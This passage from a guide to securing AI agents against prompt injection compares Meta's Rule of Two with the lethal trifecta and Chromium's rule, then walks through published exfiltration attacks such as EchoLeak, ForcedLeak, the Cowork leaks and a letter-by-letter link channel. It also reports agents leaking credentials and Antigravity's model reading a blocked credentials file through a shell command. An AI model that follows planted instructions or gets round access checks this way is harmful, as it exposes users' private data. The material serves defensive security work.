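Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant much like Willison's Marvin. It summarises new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email that instructs Email-Bot to gather private messages and forward them. Meta describes three ways to stop the attack, each of which leaves Email-Bot with two of the three properties.

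In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the attacker's email never reaches the context window. In the [AC] configuration, Email-Bot reads anything and sends anything but has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in Meta's example of a test environment used for training. The model may still follow the planted instructions, but it has no sensitive data to send to the attacker. In the [AB] configuration, Email-Bot reads all the mail but can send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

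These choices are not equally useful. Nobody could manage a real inbox with the [AC] version. The [BC] version would ignore a first email from a new customer, and it needs software to sort the mail before the model sees it. A security practitioner who annotated Meta's post called this sorting the big problem, since spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox. The [AB] version needs no sorting, so most people would probably choose it.

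It also has a gap. Meta says an attacker might want to use Email-Bot to steal private email or to send phishing messages to the user's friends. A list of trusted recipients prevents the theft, as long as the messages can't load anything from outside. It doesn't prevent the phishing, because the user's friends are the people most likely to be on the list. Suppose Ruth runs the [AB] version and her friend runs the [BC] version. A stranger's email could get Ruth's agent to write to the friend, whose agent would accept the message because it came from Ruth. Both agents would satisfy the rule, but the attacker's text would still reach an agent that can read private mail and send it anywhere. A person checking each draft would close the gap if they read carefully.

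### Three more of Meta's agents

Meta applies the rule to three other imaginary agents, one for each configuration.

The travel assistant is an [AB] agent. It searches the web for information about destinations and uses the traveller's private details to make bookings. Meta limits [C] with two controls. A person must confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit, and the agent can open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. If it could open addresses it wrote itself, it could send out the traveller's details by including them in an address.

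The second control depends on what counts as a trusted source. Willison explains that Claude's tool for fetching web pages had a similar limit in July 2026. It opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a companion search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul's attack used links on fetched pages to make Claude leak the user's details without writing an address itself.

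The research browser is an [AC] agent. It fills in forms, sends requests to any website and reads what comes back. Meta limits [B] by running the browser in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, with none of the user's accounts logged in. The agent gets little private information beyond the user's first request, and the user is told how their data might be shared. But that request can itself be private. If Ruth asks about treatments for her illness, a hostile page could get the agent to pass her question on.

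The internal coder is a [BC] agent. It writes and runs code across a company's systems, including some production systems, with as little human involvement as possible. Meta limits [A] by using what it calls author-lineage to filter everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. A person can review anything the filter wrongly blocks and let the agent read it.

This filter may be the hardest of the controls to build. The practitioner who annotated Meta's post points out that most commits (saved changes to code) have no signature to prove who made them. A company can check its own employees' accounts, but its software usually includes open-source libraries written by outsiders. A coding agent that couldn't read those libraries' documentation or error messages would struggle with many ordinary tasks.

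### Restricting a property is weaker than removing it

In most of these examples, Meta restricts the third property instead of removing it. Email-Bot can still write to trusted recipients, the travel assistant can still open web pages, and the research browser still has the user's request. This makes the agents much more useful but weakens the guarantee. Meta says the rule reduces the severity of risks "deterministically", meaning that the protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. That is true when an agent has no tool for sending data. When it has a restricted tool, the protection depends on how well the restriction works, and someone has to keep the list of trusted senders, recipients or websites correct.

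Human confirmation creates a different difficulty because it has two roles in the rule. Email-Bot counts as an [AB] agent if a person checks its drafts, so confirmation can keep an agent within the limit of two properties. But an agent with all three properties may also operate, as an exception to the limit, if a person approves its actions. The same Email-Bot could therefore be described as meeting the limit or as an exception to it.

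The [AB] label could mislead developers into believing they have removed a property, when the product's safety depends on an employee reading every draft carefully. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It would be clearer to count every property an agent has once someone clicks "approve", and to state separately which actions need approval. By that count, the travel assistant is a supervised [ABC] agent, since it can spend the traveller's money.

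### Switching configuration during a session

Meta allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session if the change breaks the path from [A] through [B] to [C]. In Meta's example, an agent starts as [AC] and uses the internet. It then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and removes its ability to communicate.

Suppose Ruth asks an agent to find grants for walking clubs and work out which ones her club could get. The agent first searches the web without access to the club's records. The software then turns off the web and email tools and gives the agent access to the club's accounts. If one of the web pages contained planted instructions, they are still in the context window, and the model may follow them while it reads the accounts. But the session is now [AB], so the model has no way to send out what it reads.

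That protection works only if software makes the switch, because a model that has read the planted text can't be trusted to give up its own tools. The switch must also be permanent for that session and cover less obvious outbound channels, such as images in the agent's final answer.

Meta's description mentions only disabling communication, but the software also has to block changes of state. If the agent could still edit the club's accounts, the session would combine untrusted text, access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it. Even with both blocked, the planted text could distort the advice Ruth receives, which Meta counts among the less serious outcomes.

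Meta doesn't specify which other switches are safe. Text stays in the context window, so an agent can't give up [A] after reading a hostile page, and revoking its access to the accounts doesn't remove the figures it has already seen. [C] depends on tools, so software can remove it at any time by disabling them.

An agent can switch between two-property configurations in six ways. The two switches that end in [AB] are safe because they turn off communication and changes of state. One starts from [AC], as in Meta's example, and the other from [BC], for instance when an agent reads the club's accounts and then disables its outbound tools before opening a stranger's email. The remaining four end with [C] on while the context window may still hold untrusted text or private data from earlier, so they are safe only if the agent never used the property it is giving up.

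For those four, the agent needs a new session, which helps only if the old one passes nothing harmful to it. If the agent saves notes about a web page and a later session reads them, the notes are untrusted content even though the agent wrote them. A related question in the practitioner's annotations is whether changing the agent's own memory counts as changing state under [C]. Meta's wording doesn't settle this. It probably should count when later sessions read that memory, since an attacker could use the memory to reach a session with different properties.

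### Where the two rules disagree

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it added changes of state. Meta's [A] is the same as his untrusted content, but [B] covers more than private data and [C] covers more than an outbound channel. An agent with the full trifecta therefore has all three of Meta's properties, but the reverse is not always true.

The table applies both rules to the eight possible combinations of [A], [B] and [C]. It splits the last combination in two because the rules can give different results for it.

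| Properties | Example | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A chatbot with no tools or memory | Passes | Passes |
| [A] | Summarises a public web page as plain text | Passes | Passes |
| [B] | Answers questions about notes that Ruth wrote | Passes | Passes |
| [C] | Writes a program in an empty sandbox from Ruth's description | Passes | Passes |
| [AB] | Summarises all of Ruth's email as plain text | Passes | Passes |
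| [AC] | Researches a topic on the web without her accounts | Passes if her request contains nothing private | Passes |
| [BC] | Changes company systems but reads only what staff wrote | Passes | Passes |
| [ABC] with private data and an outbound channel | Reads, searches and sends Ruth's email | Fails | Fails unless supervised |
| [ABC] without an outbound channel | Reads customers' tickets and can delete production data, but can't send anything out | Passes | Fails unless supervised |

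A customer could plant instructions in a ticket that get an agent with the power to delete production data to wipe the company's records. The trifecta test doesn't cover this attack because no data leaks. Meta's rule requires the company to keep outsiders' text away from the agent, remove its power to delete, or supervise it.

Willison and Meta have a smaller disagreement, in the other direction, about the research browser. Willison counts what the user has told a chatbot as private data, whereas Meta accepts that the agent will know the user's first request. An agent could therefore satisfy Meta's rule and still leak that request.

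The table also depends on a broad reading of [B]. Willison objected when Meta's diagram labelled pairs such as [AC] "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes access to any sensitive system. On this reading, an agent without [B] can change things and send messages, but it can't access any system that matters to its user's security.

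On this reading, [B] and [C] overlap. A tool that deletes production data gives an agent both properties, because it changes state and provides access to a sensitive system. So does any other tool that can seriously damage a system the user depends on. For this kind of harm, the Rule of Two means that an agent that reads untrusted content should not have such a tool unless someone supervises it. The three properties need to be counted separately mainly for theft, where one tool may read the data and another send it out.

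### The browser rule behind Meta's

Meta took the name and the form of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's developers added their rule to the project's documentation in 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, who noted its likeness to the trifecta more than two months before Meta's post. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to pick no more than two of:

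- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a coding mistake can corrupt the computer's memory. An attacker can exploit the mistake with a specially built file or web page and take control of the program. As of March 2019, about 125 of Chromium's 130 publicly known critical bugs were obviously caused by memory corruption. High privilege means the program can do a lot of harm if an attacker controls it. Chrome's main process, for example, can do anything the user can do on that computer.

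A developer who wants to add a feature with all three properties can rewrite the code in a safe language such as Rust, which removes the memory faults, or run it in a sandbox, which lowers its privilege. The developer can treat the input as trustworthy if the software can verify cryptographically that it comes from the browser's maker. A sandboxed process can also convert a complicated input, such as a PNG image, into a very simple format before the privileged program reads it.

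The comparison with agents works best if the language model takes the place of the unsafe language, since a hostile input can take over either one. But a Chromium developer can often choose another language, while an agent always contains a model. One of Chromium's three properties is then always present, so an agent could have untrustworthy inputs or high privilege, but not both.

Browser developers have faced the same restriction. The talk slides *What Your Browser Can Teach You…* (LeadDev, 2024) take the browser's C++ code as a given and conclude that developers must separate untrustworthy inputs from high privilege.

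Meta's rule looks more permissive, since it allows two properties even though the model is always unreliable. The two rules agree if high privilege means having both [B] and [C]. An agent that reads untrusted content must then lose its high privilege, so it can't have both [B] and [C]. This makes sense for theft, because an attacker gains little unless they can both read private data and send it out.

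The analogy is weaker for repairs. Chromium's developers can remove unsafe code piece by piece, and they have already replaced a C++ parser for a common data format with one in Rust. Agent developers have no safe kind of model to switch to, though Meta's "until" clause allows for one in the future.

Simplifying the input also works less well against prompt injection. Converting an image to plain pixels destroys the structure that an attack on the image reader relies on. A prompt injection works through the meaning of its words, so a plain-text copy of a hostile email is as dangerous as the original. A summary by another model may be no safer. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output, and it rules out using models to clean data. Developers can instead restrict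 the output to a simple type, such as a list of numbers, which has no room for instructions.

Chromium offers a precedent for relaxing such a rule. It lets RE2, a library that searches for patterns in text, process hostile input at high privilege, because the patterns follow a limited grammar and the library has withstood years of testing against such input. Testing might justify a similar exception for a language model, but the case would be harder to make because a model accepts anything that people can write.

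Chromium's security team generally refuses new features that have all three properties, and Chromium's documentation acknowledges that this has prevented developers from shipping features. Some older code still breaks the rule. For example, the part of Chrome that handles network traffic on Windows is written in C++, reads untrusted data and has no sandbox by default. Chromium tracks these cases and tries to fix them over time, and a company with many existing agents could do the same.

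### Tools that declare their properties

Meta's post ends by proposing that MCP and similar standards allow tools to be labeled with which of the three properties they involve. The software running an agent could then allow a call, block it or ask for approval, according to the developer's policy, and users would no longer have to work out for themselves which properties their tools combine.

MCP already had some labels of this kind. Since March 2025, a server has been able to mark whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that software should assume the worst about a tool with no labels. These labels capture parts of [A] and [C], but none marks a tool that reads private data, so an application can't check the Rule of Two with them alone.

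Few applications made much use of the labels. In March 2026, no MCP application let users filter tools by label or showed the labels when asking for approval. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Developers of autonomous agents tended to see confirmations as a nuisance and relied on sandboxes instead, while large companies wanted more labels than MCP provided.

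Five proposals for new or related labels were open at that time. The one closest to Meta's idea, written by GitHub and OpenAI employees, would mark how trustworthy and how sensitive data is. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to consider such proposals together, but the group can only make recommendations. By late November 2026, none of the five was on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals.

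A malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only, so an application should rely on labels only from servers it trusts. A label also can't stop a tool from sending data. The Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxes for anything that needs a guarantee, and treats labels as one source of information for the software that decides what to allow.

The rule has spread faster as advice. Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, based a guide to securing agents on it. The guide lists nine controls on data access, inputs and outbound connections. The security company Sophos presents the rule as a more general form of the trifecta. This suggests that security teams find the rule easy to explain and apply, but it doesn't show how many attacks the rule has prevented.

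Meta's personal agent, Muse, needs all three properties. It came out on 8 September 2026 and can read a user's email, browse the web, run commands and act through other apps, often unattended. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. The agent works in an isolated part of a cloud computer and never sees the user's real credentials. All its contact with the outside world passes through a separate component called the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Forkast reports that the Sentinel monitors the agent's actions and asks for authorisation.

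Under the Rule of Two, Muse would therefore have to qualify as a supervised agent, and the Sentinel and the user's approvals would have to provide the reliable validation that the exception requires. Meta expects some attacks to get through and offers researchers up to $130,000 for reporting a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

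## Closing the outbound channel

Willison calls the outbound channel "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making an AI product much less useful. The other two properties are usually the reason for having the agent.

Ordinary software is also well suited to enforcing this limit, because everything an agent sends out passes through it. The app that displays the agent's answers, or the software that handles its computer's network connection, can apply a fixed rule that a persuasive email can't change.

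Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Its training to distrust text from tools didn't help, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defences were to block the outgoing request or to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

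Closing the channel can even make an agent more convenient. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default and confines changes to the project folder. Claude can work inside those limits largely without asking, and permission requests fell by 84% when Anthropic introduced the sandbox.

Few products close the channel completely, though. Chat apps display links and images, research agents have to look things up, and most agents must contact their maker's servers to work at all. Developers therefore allow some requests and try to make sure they are harmless. Attackers have repeatedly found ways to exploit the allowed requests.

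### Filters on links and images

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In early 2025 it couldn't send email by itself, so an attacker's best way to get data out was through a link or image in the answer on the employee's screen.

Microsoft had several controls against this. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recount how the security company Aim Security got past all of them in January 2025 with a single email, in the attack now known as EchoLeak:

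- A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions. The email read like a note to an employee, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. It covered the usual way of writing them in Markdown, the simple formatting code that chatbots use, but not a less common one.
- The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites. The list included a Microsoft Teams address that fetched other web pages on request, so Teams passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

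The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked if they asked Copilot an ordinary question and its search picked up the email. Willison (2025) adds that the attackers covered several common office topics in the email to make this more likely. They also got Copilot to leave the email out of its answer, so the employee had no reason to suspect the message.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and knew of no attack on a customer.

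Reddy and Gujral rated eight kinds of defence against each step of the attack. For the final step, the automatic leak, they expected four to succeed: lists of permitted addresses, strict browser rules about what a page may load, a proxy that loads only images with a valid signature, and human review. They expected two to fail there: labelling outside text and checking outgoing requests to see if they contain private data. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are judgements. Copilot already had a list of permitted sites, and one bad entry was enough to defeat it.

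The same product leaked in a similar way about a year later. In June 2026, the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack that began when an employee clicked on a link. Microsoft's software removed dangerous content from Copilot's answers, but eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the browser could briefly display an answer before the removal took effect. That gave the browser time to request an image through Bing's image search, which was on the approved list and then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

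Such a filter has to catch every way of writing a link and run before the browser acts on the link. An app that shows answers as plain text avoids both problems, but its users lose clickable sources and pictures, which matters more in a research tool than in an email assistant.

### Allow-lists of domains

An allow-list blocks every destination except those on the list. It is stronger than a filter because an attacker can't send data to an unlisted site by writing the link in a new way. But somebody has to decide that each listed site is safe, and that decision can be wrong or go out of date.

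One of Salesforce's lists of trusted domains went out of date. Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies run AI agents on those records. Many companies also have a Salesforce sales enquiry form on their websites that anyone can fill in. In an attack called ForcedLeak, the security company Noma Security planted instructions in one of these enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent looked up other people's contact details and put them in an image's web address.

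Salesforce's software loaded images only from approved domains, but Salesforce's registration of one of these domains had expired. *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the domain was on sale for as little as $5. Noma bought it and received the data there.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected the list. From 8 September it also enforced a second allow-list, called Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from producing links to unlisted sites. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators must add every outside domain their agents need, or risk disrupting their service. Each customer must now maintain its own list, and a domain on it could expire just as Salesforce's did.

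Data can leave such a system by routes other than images. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company also began requiring a person to confirm before its standard agents add a comment to a support case.

The built-in browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity could open only listed domains, but the default list included a public testing service where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that a planted web page could get the agent to send code and cloud credentials there. Antigravity was also supposed to keep the agent from reading the file that held the credentials. According to Willison, when the file-reading tools blocked access, the model read the file with a system command instead. Google already listed data theft through the browser among Antigravity's known issues and said it was working on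 a fix.

The testing service was a poor choice, but a company can't always avoid listing a risky site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. The virtual machine can contact only listed domains. The list has to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't work without it.

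In January 2026, two days after Cowork came out, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that entry. A user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files, along with a document from the internet that contained hidden instructions. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The API accepts files from anyone with an account, and the hidden instructions supplied the attacker's credentials. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5.

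The software that checked Cowork's requests had worked as designed, since each request went to a listed domain. Anthropic says it had thought of the allow-list as a filter on destinations, but that an entry is better understood as a "capability grant". Listing a domain permits everything that can be done there, including uploads to a stranger's account.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the same weakness to Anthropic in October 2025, before Cowork existed, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged the problem but did not fix it. After the Cowork report, Anthropic said it would update the virtual machine, according to Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026). In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai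 Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* described a theft of private conversations from the ordinary Claude chat through the same upload route, with no extra tools connected.

Anthropic fixed this by narrowing the permission. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now passes on a request to the API only if the request carries the virtual machine's own token. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's credentials. It has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

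This rule is better than a list of domains because it specifies the account as well as the site. It is also harder to copy, because Anthropic designed the API and issues the tokens, whereas a company whose agents use 30 outside services would need to understand how each service identifies its users.

A company also needs to know what is on its list. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service runs agents for other businesses and lets them restrict which sites an agent contacts. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* found that the list in force contained six more hosts than the customer had configured, including an outside error-reporting service. Customers can't assess whether an extra host could leak data if they don't know it is there.

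### Messages to oneself

Some products let an agent send messages without approval if the only recipient is its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork (a separate product from Claude Cowork) worked this way in May 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent would ask permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it didn't ask when the message went to the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

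The exemption can let data leak even though the user already has access to everything the agent can read, because Outlook and Teams load images from outside sites when they display a message. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the agent sent the user a Teams message with stolen data in the address of an image. The data leaked only when the user opened the message.

Microsoft's file storage can create links that let anyone who has them download a file without a password. The agent collected these links and put them in the message, so it didn't have to fit the files themselves into the address. The attacker could then use the links to download the files.

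The attack succeeded in all five trials. The planted text took up five lines of an 81-line skill file, a set of instructions for the agent that people often download from the internet. PromptArmor also confirmed that the attack worked on Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the most capable models, which searched more thoroughly than the default setting and leaked more documents. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that using a newer model did not prevent this particular attack.

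PromptArmor treats the leak as a consequence of the product's design and names no fix from Microsoft. It advises administrators to reduce what their users' accounts can access, and says they can also block downloads of sensitive files. Employees can then view those files only in a browser, and they can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Blocking external images in messages written by an agent would restrict users much less. Microsoft could make that change for everyone, but a customer would have to find a setting for it in each app that displays the messages.

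Employers can't count on their own network monitoring to catch such leaks either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature, which does lengthy web research. Researchers connected the feature to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with hidden instructions. In repeated tests, the agent always searched the inbox for sensitive data and visited a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI could have blocked it, and it might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the company's network.

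### Bans on addresses that the model writes

Most of these leaks depended on the model writing a web address with private data inside it. Anthropic's web fetch tool, released to developers in September 2025, doesn't accept such addresses. The surrounding software checks that the exact address has already appeared in the conversation, so the model can't override the rule.

This inconveniences users little, since they mostly want Claude to open pages they have named or a search has found. Willison praised the idea but noticed that many applications paste text from outsiders into what the software labels as the user's message, so an attacker's address could count as one the user supplied.

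A single address of this kind is fairly harmless. The attacker chose it before the model read any private data, so a visit reveals only that the agent followed the instruction. But an attacker who supplies many addresses can learn something from which one the agent picks. If there are *k* links to choose from, one visit can reveal up to

log₂ *k* bits

of information. With 26 links that is about 4.7 bits, or one letter of the alphabet.

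Ayush Paul's attack used this kind of choice. Because the tool could open links on pages it had already fetched, Paul's site could offer Claude a new set of links after every visit, and Claude spelled out the user's details letter by letter. Such a channel is fast enough to leak a name or an employer, but much too slow for a folder of documents.

This gap was part of the published design. Anthropic's developer documentation had included links from fetched pages among the permitted addresses since September 2025, and had warned of some remaining risk. Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem itself, and paid no reward.

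After the fix, Claude can no longer follow links from page to page, so a user who wants it to read a long online manual may have to supply the addresses. A very small channel probably remains, because an attacker who owned several of the pages in one set of search results could learn a few bits from which of them Claude opened. The attacker would have to predict the search and get their pages into the results.

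A ban of this kind would also have stopped the leak through Notion's search tool, which Abi Raghuram reported a day after the company released its new agents in September 2025. The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. A search term goes to a search company, whose records an attacker normally can't see, but a request for a web address goes to the site's owner, who may be the attacker.

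Developers can further restrict Anthropic's tool to a list of domains. Willison considers this much stronger, provided nobody can use any of those domains to leak data. He calls finding such domains "a tricky proposition", and the later leaks from Antigravity and Claude Cowork supported his view.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has gone further than most companies by offering Lockdown Mode, a setting that closes many outbound channels at once. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for companies, schools and health organisations. OpenAI began releasing it to personal accounts and small businesses on 4 June.

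In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker who plants an address on a page therefore never receives a request from ChatGPT's browsing. OpenAI turns off any feature in this mode for which it can't give this kind of strong guarantee. The table shows the rules listed on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, in early December 2026.

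| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, which may be out of date or missing |
| Images in answers | May not appear, and ChatGPT can't retrieve any from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Can't use the network |
| Downloading files to analyse | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
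| Connected apps in managed workplaces | Administrators decide |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

Planted instructions can still reach the model in a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. The model can also still access private data, because memory and uploads remain on. The protection depends almost entirely on blocking the outbound channel, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it has closed every route. It lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

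The exception for Codex is large. In the spring of 2026, PromptArmor leaked a user's emails through Codex for Everything. OpenAI has fixed that flaw, but people who turn on Lockdown Mode to protect their mail could easily assume that it covers every OpenAI product they use.

Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, and will sometimes need to, for instance to check today's train times. This is a weak point because planted text that can influence an answer could get ChatGPT to recommend turning the mode off.

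OpenAI has slightly broadened its view of who needs the mode. In February it said the mode was for a small group of very security-conscious people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users didn't need it. By June it was offering the mode to anyone who wanted a more cautious ChatGPT for sensitive work. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the mode suits people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

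That advice makes sense for attacks aimed at a particular person, but less so for an attack like Paul's, which would have worked on anyone whose assistant visited the site. The main reason to leave the mode off is that it removes deep research and agent mode, two of ChatGPT's most powerful features, and relies on stored web pages, which may give somebody planning a coastal walk last month's tide times. A reasonable compromise for most people is to turn the mode on for chats that involve medical, legal or financial documents.

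Administrators of managed workplaces choose which apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust. Even with a trusted app, it warns against letting ChatGPT make changes through the app unless they are confident that an attacker can't see the result. Letting ChatGPT read data through a trusted app is less risky, although it gives the model more private data that could leak by another route.

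### Checking a permitted destination

OpenAI's advice about apps applies to every control described here. A permitted destination is safe only if no attacker can read what arrives there. A reputable owner doesn't guarantee this, since Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Anthropic owned, or had once owned, most of the sites through which data escaped.

Someone who wants to add a site to an allow-list therefore has to check how it behaves. A site that fetches other addresses on request is unsafe because it will forward whatever the agent sends. A site where strangers can open accounts and collect what arrives is also unsafe, unless the software also checks which account the agent is using. This behavior can change when a company adds a feature or lets a registration lapse, so somebody has to repeat the check. If the destination is a mailbox or a chat, the check has to include what the app does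 when a person opens the message.

Long lists are risky for this reason. Suppose that each entry has a 1% chance of being readable by an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that a list of *n* entries contains at least one such site is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5% for five entries and 39% for fifty. The 1% is only an illustration, and real entries differ widely. But an attacker needs just one bad entry, so a company gains more by removing sites that its agents rarely use than by examining the familiar ones again.

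A leak through a permitted site is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that a hijacked agent's log shows only a successful, authorised request. Companies can't expect to notice such a leak by watching for errors.

The list for Marvin could be very short. Marvin could save its replies as drafts in Ruth's mailbox and have no other way to send anything. Ruth would still have to make sure her mail app doesn't load outside images when she opens a draft, and read each draft before she sends it.

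## Withholding private data or untrusted content

An agent that answers customers' emails has to send replies, so its developer can't close the outbound channel. The developer can withhold private data or untrusted content instead. If the agent needs both, the developer can sometimes split the job between two models, so that the model with the permissions never reads the untrusted content.

### Keeping private data out of reach

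Meta's research browser has no logged-in accounts, but a malicious page can still get it to open anything that needs no password, such as an unprotected page on an office network. The protection ends if the user logs in to a site during the session.

A test environment protects real records only if it contains neither the records nor credentials for the system that holds them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists places where a hijacked agent with a command line could find credentials, including configuration files, logs of earlier automated jobs and the details Linux keeps about running programs. GitHub therefore runs its automated agents in a firewalled container (a sealed-off environment) and routes their tool calls through a gateway in a separate container.

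Agents that work on real data need narrowly scoped credentials, which limit what data they can open and what they can do with it. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that its MCP server now offers an agent only the tools that its access token permits. A read-only token, like Supabase's read-only setting, prevents the agent from altering or deleting records but not from leaking them by another route.

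The range of data a credential covers matters more for theft. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on software projects. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, the attack used a public issue to steer an agent that could both read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. After its own GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs advised allowing only one repository per session, which would have stopped this attack too.

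Even an agent with carefully limited permissions can leak whatever it is allowed to read. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Amazon that gives each agent a fixed set of permissions and checks every tool call against them. They acknowledge that an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. It is safer to keep the key in separate software that uses it to make requests for the agent.

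If an agent must hold a key to a paid service, the owner can at least cap spending on that key. With a £20 cap, someone who steals the key can't run up a £2,000 bill. But the thief can still read anything the key gives access to, and may use up the allowance before the owner does.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof checker to analyse 25 small agent designs. One of them shows why capping the number of messages an agent can send doesn't protect secrets. The agent may send only one message per run, and its task is to send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email gets it to send a private reset code first, which uses up the allowance, so the software blocks the legitimate reply. A cap does work if the agent sends its own message before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacker then has no message left to use.

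### Filtering by author

To withhold untrusted content, a developer has to decide whose text the agent may read. An email assistant can accept mail only from trusted senders, as in Meta's [BC] version of Email-Bot. On a software project, the decision can also depend on whether someone has reviewed the text.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter of this kind. It places each item in one of five levels:

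- merged: changes that the project has accepted into its main code
- approved: content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories
- unapproved: content from other contributors, including first-time ones
- none: content from people with no history on the project
- blocked: content from people the project has banned

The software removes everything below the chosen level before it assembles the agent's context, so the model never sees it. Public repositories use "approved" by default. GitHub lets project maintainers make exceptions by naming an outside contractor as trusted, or by approving a single item with a label after reading it. They can also withhold an item with a label, which overrides any approval.

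The filter is least useful for agents whose job is to handle input from strangers. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* describes a maintenance agent that helps with incoming issues. Its filter uses the lower level "unapproved" because the default would hide reports from first-time contributors. Those reports may contain planted instructions, so the agent needs some other limit.

### A hijacked account and a shared document

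An author filter checks only the account, so it will accept anything an attacker writes from a trusted colleague's compromised account. Accepting only merged content is safer on projects where a second person must review each change, but it excludes ordinary messages because they are never merged.

The damage also depends on which privileges the agent has when it acts on the message. If it keeps its owner's full access, an attacker who hijacks the colleague's account can reach everything the owner can read. Under the principle David C cites, the agent keeps only the sender's privileges, so the attacker gains nothing that the colleague's account didn't already provide.

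A shared document is harder to filter. Ruth may own her club's walk schedule but let anyone with the link edit it. A filter that checks the owner would accept the whole document, including a paragraph that a stranger added. To catch that paragraph, the filter would need a record of who wrote each part, but many tools pass a document to the agent as a single block of text.

GitHub's rule for private repositories has the same weakness. It treats everything in them as approved, which is reasonable when only staff can write there. But if a company used a program to copy customers' emails into private issues, much as Zendesk's link to Jira did in the Cursor attack, the rule would treat those emails as approved too.

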